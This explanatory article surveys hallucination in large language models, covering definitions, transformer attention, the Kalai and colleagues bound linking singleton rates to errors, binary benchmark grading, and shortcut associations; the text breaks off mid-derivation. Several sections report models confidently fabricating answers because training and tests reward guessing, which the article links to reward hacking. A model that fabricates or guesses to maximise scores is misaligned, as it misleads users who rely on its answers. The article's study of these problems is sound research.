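# Hallucination in Large Language Models, and How Long Contexts and Bias Make It Worse

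## Hallucination, context windows and bias: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it, one piece at a time, from patterns in a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their output is fluent and often correct, but it sometimes contains a plausible statement that is false or that is not supported by the source the model was given or cited. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. It may be a wrong date, an invented quotation, a claim in a summary that is not in the original document, or a reference to a paper that does not exist.

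The best-documented cases come from courts. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief against the airline Avianca that cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted "copies" of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists that case, *Mata v. Avianca*, and later decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The total had reached 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The numbers fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second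 and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and does not think the total is high, all things considered. The database covers only what judges noticed, however, and a real case cited for a point it does not make is harder to notice than a case that does not exist.

### How a language model produces text

A model processes text as tokens, which are chunks such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. After "The capital of Australia is", the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.15, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, "Sydney"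 comes up about one time in seven, and the rest of the answer continues from there.

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. The training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

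Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next in the document. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.8, the token adds 0.22 to the loss; if the model gave it 0.01, it adds 4.6. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions, as the survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes. This stage is called post-training. In one common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Other versions reward answers that an automatic grader marks as correct.

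A trained model can draw on its weights and its context when it answers a question. The weights store what the model learned in training, and they stay fixed during a conversation. The context holds the user's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can process at once. Some current models accept a million tokens, enough for several novels.

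### Attention, step by step

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. Its central operation, attention, moves information from one token to another. For example, to continue the fragment "The ferry left Oslo at noon because it" sensibly, the model has to bring information about the ferry to the position of "it". The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers.

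1. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices. The results are a query, which encodes what kind of information is relevant at that position; a key, which encodes what kind of information the token offers; and a value, which is the information itself.
2. It compares the query of "it" with the key of each earlier token by taking their dot product, a number that grows as the two vectors line up. Suppose this gives 4 for "ferry", 2 for "Oslo" and 0 for "noon". The model divides by the square root of the key's length. With keys of four numbers that means dividing by 2, so the scores become 2, 1 and 0.
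3. It turns the scores into shares with a function called softmax, which raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total. That gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and hence shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. It multiplies each value by its share and adds them up. The new information at "it" is then about two-thirds "ferry".

In symbols, with $q$, $k$ and $v$ for queries, keys and values and $d$ for the length of a key, the output at position $i$ is

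$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The example leaves out the other tokens in the fragment. A real model runs many such operations in parallel in each of its dozens of layers, and each layer also has a small neural network that processes every token's vector separately. Because the shares always add up to one, a larger share for one token leaves less for the others. Adding a thousand tokens with a score of 0 to the example would reduce the share of "ferry" from 67% to under 1%. Training can offset this by widening the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens, but each added token still takes some share from the rest.

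A causal mask prevents a token from using information from later tokens. The model sets the attention scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The opening of a document can therefore influence every later position, far more than the last line, which can influence only itself and any text that follows.

Dot products alone do not reflect word order, so the model needs positional encoding to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". In the widely used rotary version, the model rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

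Residual connections add a layer's output to the vector that entered the layer, instead of replacing that vector. This gives a token's original information a direct path through all the layers, alongside the information that attention adds.

### What counts as a hallucination

The term "hallucination" has changed meaning more than once. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Once models could answer questions without a document, the term came to mean a fluent statement that is wrong about the world.

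The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one of these usages and not under another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is told in its prompt that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might well call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, but a researcher who tests factual knowledge might not, because it is true.

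A statement can also be unsupported without being false. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, gives the standard pair of examples. If a source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the summary contradicts its source, which is called an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and this is not in the source, the hallucination is extrinsic. The added statement may be true, but nobody can confirm it from the source.

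Liu and colleagues try to bring all this under one definition. Whoever judges an answer must first name a reference world $W$ (the facts that count as true), the part of it that the model has access to, and a policy $P$ for which source wins when two conflict. The judge then splits the answer $y$ into its separate claims $C(y)$ and marks each one true, false or unknown, given the prompt $x$. The answer hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

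$$\exists\, c \in C(y): \; T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

This makes the judge's assumptions visible, which is useful. But the definition does not automatically count a claim judged "unknown" as a hallucination, so it is too narrow for anyone relying on a model's sources. An answer that attributes a statement to a document that does not contain it misleads the reader even if the statement is true. The broader definition therefore covers both false and unsupported statements. Researchers use the term "groundedness" for whether text in the context, or a checkable source, supports a statement.

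Definitions of hallucination also differ on whether the error must be confident. A model that answers "I don't know" has not given the right answer, but it has not misled anyone. This is called abstention, and many studies do not distinguish it from error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 conference papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The study also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

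Kim and colleagues took questions that two small open models had answered wrongly and asked them again in many different wordings. For 36% of the questions, the models gave confident wrong answers every time. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, while the share for which the models expressed some uncertainty and gave no correct answer rose from 2% to 32%.

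### One answer, claim by claim

Suppose someone asks a model what came of *Mata v. Avianca*. It replies that the court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered the firm to buy citation-checking software, and that appeals courts have since quoted the decision. It cites only the 2023 decision. The case and the fine are real, but the software order is made up for this example.

| Claim | True? | Does the 2023 decision support it? | Hallucination? |
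|---|---|---|---|
| The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The court ordered the firm to buy software | No | No | Yes, on any of the definitions |
| Appeals courts have since quoted the decision | Yes | No, it happened later | Only if lack of support counts |

Anyone who looks up the citation will find a real case and may check no further. Hicks makes the same distinction for legal work, where a lookup tool catches a case that does not exist, but only a careful reading shows whether a real case supports the point. If the user had pasted in a news report that misprinted the fine as $50,000, the model's correct figure would contradict the prompt, as in the Holmes example.

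The hallucination rate also depends on how hallucinations are counted, so it means little without the total it is divided by. For the same answer, a fact-checker would count one bad claim in three, while a stricter reader who also wants support for every claim would count two in three. A benchmark that grades whole answers would record one hallucinated answer out of one.

Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, called for a more accurate metaphor, and "confabulation", a clinical term for false memories produced without intent to deceive, has since gained supporters. *Confabulation* (2024) favours the term partly because it does not imply that a model perceives anything and is more considerate towards people with mental disorders, but *AI Hallucinations* (2024) objects that it has mental-health connotations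 too. Researchers also define confabulation differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist through every rewording. Others, including *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback increases every type of bullshit it measured. A reply in Times Higher Education, *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that the label reflects a misunderstanding of both Frankfurt's moral project and the technology. "Hallucination" remains the usual term and appears in most of the evidence.

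### Three senses of bias

"Bias" has at least three meanings in this literature, and writers do not always say which they intend.

Frequency bias comes from how often terms appear together in training text. If "Sydney" appears near "Australia" on far more pages than "Canberra" does, the model becomes more likely to answer "Sydney" even when the correct answer is "Canberra". Such an association can become strong enough to override the prompt, in which case it is called a shortcut association.

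Position bias is a model's tendency to give text more or less weight depending on where it appears in the input, regardless of its content. The same paragraph may influence a model's answer more at the start or end of a long input than in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

Social and linguistic bias is a tendency to favour certain groups, cultures, languages or opinions, including the opinion that the user has just expressed. Lamba and colleagues list biased training data among the causes of hallucination, and cite models that responded to Arabic prompts with ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne where something from the local culture would have fitted better. These responses show a Western bias but not hallucination, since a suggestion of ravioli is neither false nor unsupported. For this kind of bias to cause hallucination, it would have to make a model state more falsehoods,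 for example about thinly documented people or in languages with less training text. Frequency bias could have the same effect, so these senses of bias overlap in practice.

### Where the explanations part ways

Researchers have offered three main explanations of why models hallucinate. The first is that models guess because both their training and the tests that rank them reward a lucky guess more than an honest "I don't know". The second is that a stronger association overrides correct information the model already has, either in its weights or in the prompt. The third is that, in long inputs, the relevant passage is present but has too little effect on the answer.

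All three explanations can be true, each of different errors, but they suggest different remedies. If rewarded guessing is the main cause, developers should change the scoring. If models misuse the information they already have, giving them more documents may help little, and could do harm when the input is long. Several narrower questions therefore matter. Is the weakness in the middle of long inputs built into the transformer, or does the model learn it from data? Does length itself do damage, or only the distracting text that comes with it? Do models stop inventing things when they are given sources? How much does unintended bias add to the errors? Could any combination of remedies eliminate hallucination?

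## The view that models guess because training and tests reward it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that models guess because training and tests reward it. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*. The paper argues that pretraining produces a model that states some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true, because for many facts the text gives no clue to distinguish an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood. Post-training then leaves much of the guessing in place, because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

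The researchers use birthdays as their running example. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and got three different wrong titles.

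### From judging statements to producing them

The mathematics starts with a task that looks easier than writing: deciding whether a given statement is valid. Take a finite set of plausible statements and split it into the valid ones, $V$, and the errors, $E$. Assume that the training text, with distribution $p$, contains only valid statements. Now build a quiz by tossing a coin for each item. On heads, draw a statement from the training distribution. On tails, pick one of the errors, each with the same chance. Kalai and colleagues call the task of telling valid items from errors "Is-It-Valid". The quiz items follow a 50/50 mixture:

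$$D(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/2 & \text{if } x \in V \\ 1/(2|E|) & \text{if } x \in E \end{cases}$$

Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability $\hat p(x)$ to every statement. The rule is to classify a statement as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, and as an error otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of quiz items that this rule gets wrong, and let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model produces an error when it generates a statement itself. Then

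$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

where $A$ is the set of statements above the threshold. The term $|V|/|E|$ is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term $\delta$ compares how often the model's own output lands in $A$ with how often the training text does.

The proof splits the statements at the threshold.

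1. Above it, the rule's mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each one adds $1/(2|E|)$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. But the model generates that same error with probability above $1/|E|$, so it adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$.
2. Below it, the rule's mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. If $B$ is everything below the threshold, these add $p(B)/2$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.
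3. The model's own output lands in $B$ with probability at least $p(B) - \delta$. Valid statements can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, since there are $|V|$ of them and each has probability at most $1/|E|$. The rest is false, so the model's errors in $B$ come to at least $p(B) - |V|/|E| - \delta$.
4. Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives the bound.

A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. One date is right and the other 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. The rule misclassifies all the true items and none of the false ones, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound then puts the error rate at 99.725% or more, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

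A model can escape the bound by always answering "I don't know", which is never false. But if the training text always gives a date, all of this model's output lies above the threshold and none of the training text does, so $\delta$ equals 1, its largest possible value. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why pretraining would not produce such a model.

### Why δ is small after pretraining

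The reason lies in the loss that pretraining minimises. Suppose someone takes a trained model, multiplies the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor $s$, and rescales so that the total is one again. Up to a constant, the average loss on the training text becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\,p(A)\log s + \log\big(s\,\hat p(A) + 1 - \hat p(A)\big)$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. The size of that slope is $\delta$. If 30% of a model's output lies above the threshold but only 20% of the training text does, the slope is 0.1, and turning $s$ down a little lowers the loss. Training keeps adjusting the weights while such an easy gain remains, so it should end close to $\delta = 0$, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

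A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It concerns only one threshold, and even the model that knows nothing about birthdays satisfies it. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A language model that never erred would have to be badly calibrated, with a large $\delta$, whereas the standard pretraining loss favors a small $\delta$.

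### Facts that appear only once

The bound does not determine how large $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is. For facts that follow no pattern, its size depends on how many of them are missing from the training text. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 gives an estimate.

Imagine ten training examples about birthdays: six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie, and one each about two people nobody has heard of. Two of the ten examples concern someone who appears exactly once, so the singleton rate is 20%. Turing's estimate is that about 20% of further examples would concern someone new. To see why, remove one of the ten at random. It concerns a person missing from the other nine exactly when that person appeared once, which has a chance of 20%. In symbols, if fact $i$ has probability $p_i$ and there are $N$ examples,

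$$\mathbb{E}[\text{singleton rate}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$$

where the missing mass is the probability that the next example is new. The two sums differ by at most $1/N$.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) first connected this estimate to hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where they called it the "monofact rate". Their example is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should assign such sentences a high probability, but almost any it makes up will be false. If half of the sentences of this kind in the training text report something that appears nowhere else, about half of those a calibrated model generates should be false.

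The 2025 preprint adds prompts and the option of saying "I don't know", which their result did not include. In its "arbitrary facts" model, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. The training text either gives that answer or says "I don't know".

For a question that the training text never answers, the trained model cannot depend on the correct answer in any way. Suppose the Is-It-Valid rule accepts a share $q$ of the candidate dates. It then rejects the true date with probability $1-q$ and accepts a random wrong date with probability $q$. True and false items are equally common in the quiz, so the rule is wrong half the time, whatever $q$ is. The factor of 2 in the bound turns that half back into a whole, which makes $2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ at least about as large as the missing mass, and hence the singleton rate,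 $\text{sr}$. With the sampling error included, the following holds with probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know".

Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples:

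$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^8}{\sqrt{10^8}} - \delta \;\approx\; 0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - \delta \;\approx\; 0.18 - \delta$$

After pretraining alone, at least about 18% of the model's responses to such questions, minus $\delta$, would be wrong dates, counting each "I don't know" as a response. With only a million examples, this floor drops to about 8% because the sampling term is larger. The preprint also describes a calibrated method with an error rate close to the floor. It memorises every date it has seen and, for the rest, either picks a date at random or abstains, with abstentions as frequent as in the training text. In the 18% example, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so no argument of this kind could raise the floor much further.

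Collecting more text does not necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural distributions, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection. They also note that developers remove duplicates from training text. The web has many meeting minutes and similar posts with details that nobody repeats.

Kalai and Vempala say that the bound does not cover every kind of hallucination. They find no statistical reason for errors on "systematic" facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule. They also find none for invented references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, a university page and several indexes, so few papers are singletons. Court decisions are presumably similar, so the singleton rate does little to explain the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*.

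Kalai and colleagues attribute some of these other errors to models that fit the task badly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. Kalai and colleagues also list as causes questions that are too hard to compute, prompts unlike anything in training, and falsehoods copied from the training text.

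### Why right-or-wrong grading never favours "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests works against this.

A grader is binary if it gives every response either 1 or 0, gives 0 to every form of "I don't know", and gives 1 to at least one other response. The test-taker does not know which response scores 1, but there are finitely many plausible answers and at least one of them does, so at least one must have a probability above zero of scoring 1. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best response under a binary grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. For example, someone who has no idea when a person was born has an expected score of 1/365 if they guess a random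 birthday.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models each answer 60 correctly. For the other 40, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. The model that guesses ranks higher on accuracy, 64% to 60%, although over a third of its answers are false.

### Stating the price of a mistake

The remedy in the preprint is to take points off for wrong answers and to say so in the question. The instructions name a confidence target $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For an answer that is right with probability $c$, the expected score is

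$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when $c(1-t) > (1-c)\,t$, which simplifies to $c > t$, so the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds the target.

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The preprint lists it as 2, which is the penalty for a target of two-thirds. The error changes whether a model that is 70% confident should answer. With a penalty of 3, answering loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain, but with a penalty of 2 it would gain 0.1. The table shows several targets at the same 70% confidence.

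| Confidence target $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 70% confidence | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | "I don't know" |

With a target of 0.75, the model that guessed in the invented example would score 64 − 108 = −44, and the model that abstained would score 60.

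Several Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, and researchers had already tried such penalties in hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first is to state the penalty in the prompt. A model that isn't given the penalty has no basis for setting how cautious to be, so no single model can be best under every possible penalty. Once the prompt states it, one policy is best for all penalties, and a tester can check for that policy by comparing accuracy and error rates as the penalty changes. They call this "behavioural calibration" because it concerns when a model answers and doesn't require it to report its confidence as a percentage. The second proposal is to add penalties to the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which grades repairs to real software, instead of to another specialised hallucination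 test.

The *Nature* version calls such tests "open-rubric" evaluations because the test-taker can see how mistakes are graded. It also adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. According to the notes on the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the researchers asked four frontier models all 4,326 questions under different instructions about abstaining, and graded the replies with SimpleQA's grading prompt. This design can measure how much a trained model adjusts its guessing to the instructions, but it can't show whether benchmark scores caused the guessing, because it doesn't change the training.

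### Ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in June 2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which covers software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. Nine of the ten used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". Those nine were SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and seven leaderboard benchmarks covering science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH) and reasoning (BBH and MuSR).

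The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. HELM contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" can earn credit. One is BBQ, a test for social bias. In one of its questions, a Christian and a Muslim have both run from the scene of a bomb, and the model is asked who probably planted it. The only correct answer is that nobody can tell. But BBQ is on a separate safety leaderboard, which supports the preprint's point that the headline tests are the ones that reward guessing.

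Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and most models did badly. Kalai and colleagues do not accept this calibration score as a measure of hallucination, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would score perfectly.

### What the "arbitrary facts" leave out

The singleton-rate bound is a theorem, so any dispute about it concerns its assumptions. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, set these out for Kalai and Vempala's original version. True statements must be rare among all possible statements, and every statement absent from the training text must be equally likely to be true. The framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. By this definition, a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something Wikipedia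 does not contain, even if the statement is true.

Under these assumptions, calibration matters less than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. Das and Srivastava prove that any model that produces statements outside its training text will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They also show that a larger training set alone cannot remove the problem for such a model. Giving up calibration helps only to the extent that it stops a model from producing new statements.

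That conclusion is hard to avoid if every unseen statement is an equally poor bet. Real facts are often not like that. A birthday follows no pattern, but someone's native language is easy to guess from their birthplace, and a chemist can tell a promising compound from an absurd one. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumptions a model could hardly ever state a true fact that it had not seen. They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible without settling. If a statement that the model draws from this frontier is true with average probability $\gamma$, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations there is

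$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$ the model produces one discovery per hallucination, and at $\gamma = 0.2$ one for every four.

They tested this by training models from two open families on data with different singleton rates. In one task, the models proposed chemical formulas for materials with given properties. In the other, they proposed changes to a DNA sequence to produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. More singletons in the training data consistently led to more discoveries. Cutting the singleton rate to prevent hallucinations might therefore also prevent some correct new ideas.

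The birthday calculation still holds, but its floor of 18% applies only to facts with no pattern. Nobody has measured what share of the questions people ask chatbots concern such facts.

### What happened when researchers controlled the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by building training sets whose singleton rate they controlled. They began with bigram models, simple programs that choose each item based on the one before it. Each training example was a film fact with six parts: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They sampled 10,000 examples, repeating some films more than others, and had each model generate 10,000 new ones. They counted an output as a hallucination if it was not in the set of true facts, as when it gave a real film the wrong director.

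As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated facts that were false rose in an almost straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The direction fits the theory, but the slope is only half what the simplified bound, "hallucination is at least the singleton rate", would suggest. The difference is due to miscalibration, which the full bound subtracts and which rose with the singleton rate in these models. So the singleton rate is much better at predicting which training sets will cause more hallucination than at predicting how much they will cause.

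The subtraction also suggests that deliberately miscalibrating a model could reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns did this by repeating some training examples, which concentrates the model's probability on facts it has learned well. They fine-tuned four transformer models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. In the best-known result, the singleton rate was about 28%, and they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of the smallest T5 model. Its hallucination rate in freely generated biographies fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy in completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

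The GPT-2 models are closer in design to current chatbots, but their results were weaker. Repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by 8–10%, and repeating them late made it worse. All four models are very small by 2026 standards, and the biographies have a fixed set of attributes, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about frontier models. Miao and Kearns warn that repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong. The published study was also not entirely separate from the theory it tested. It lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

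### Does benchmark scoring drive training?

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining. There is less support for the claim that models guess because of how benchmarks award points. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". The proof shows what a model would do if it maximised its score under binary grading, and the survey shows that binary grading is common, but neither shows how much of a given model's guessing comes from developers pursuing those scores.

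Indirect evidence supports the link between these rewards and guessing. Developers care about these benchmarks. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on most of the same tests. The automatic graders used in some post-training create the same incentive, even without a leaderboard. GPT-4 also became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the link, but that stage of training changed many other things, and the measurement used multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain.

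Other evidence suggests that the incentive is not decisive. The preprint cites work in which post-training reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's post on the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, though it still hallucinated. The improvement might reflect better knowledge rather than less guessing, but it shows that a developer can reduce hallucination while the main leaderboards still rank models by accuracy.

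A model may also give a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to reward. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of capability (the model cannot retrieve the fact) and an incentive (training rewards it for not abstaining), but ran no experiment to separate the two. The study tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve the information in both cases, but an honest reply would differ.

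This distinction determines whether new scoring would help, because confidence targets work only if a model has some usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found such signals, both in models' replies to questions about their own answers and in their internal activity. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, most of the persistent confident errors disappeared once the models were allowed to say "I don't know", so much of the guessing was probably avoidable. But the DeepSeek-V3 example shows that instructions alone are not always enough, since that model was also allowed not to answer the question about Kalai's birthday and still gave three wrong dates.

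Kalai and colleagues answer several objections to their view. The first is that hallucination is inevitable. They reply that this is true only of base models, and that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else. Another objection is that search will solve the problem, but they argue that binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing. They also argue that building better hallucination tests is not enough. One test can stop chatbots from beginning too many replies with "Certainly", they say, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, whereas a model that learns to abstain loses points on nearly all of them.

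"Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges that its framework is crude in places. The framework treats a biography with one false detail and a biography with twenty as the same error, and it ignores ways of expressing doubt short of "I don't know", such as giving a season instead of a date. The paper also acknowledges that any particular confidence target is somewhat arbitrary, but says this does little harm as long as the prompt states the target.

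The case is weakest for errors about information the model already has in its prompt. Kalai and Vempala say there is no clear statistical argument for why a model must contradict or embellish a document it was given, since anyone with the document can check the output against it and discard what does not match. Binary grading does not explain these errors well either, because a model that reports the document correctly would score higher than one that guesses.

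## The view that models have the right information but do not use it

Models also make mistakes when they already have the information they need. For example, in February 2026 people on social media shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, which follows from the simple fact that the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post said to walk. When the company Opper AI tested 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

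Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute such errors to shortcut associations. They argue that training text links short distances with walking so often that the association outweighs what the prompt requires. The answer "walk" is more bad advice than a false statement, so it is a hallucination only in a broad sense, but they apply the same explanation to factual errors.

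### Keys and tasks

In Hu and colleagues' theory, a model answers a question in two steps. It first identifies a "key", a cue in the prompt that suggests what kind of question it is. It then retrieves a "task", the relation or procedure that usually goes with that key. In the car-wash question, the short distance is one key, and its usual task is choosing how to travel. The car wash is another key, and its task is getting the car there. They offer the theory as an abstraction and do not claim to have found these steps inside a model.

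The model's answer is a weighted mixture over all the pairs of keys and tasks:

$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_{k,t} P(k,t \mid z)\, P(y \mid z; k,t)$$

Here $z$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, and $P(k,t \mid z)$ the weight that the model gives to key $k$ and task $t$ after processing the prompt. Each pair also has a prior weight $\pi$, which reflects how often it occurred in the training text, and a reliability $r$, the probability that it leads to its own answer. With a star for the correct pair and answer, and $s$ for the shortcut, the main theorem is

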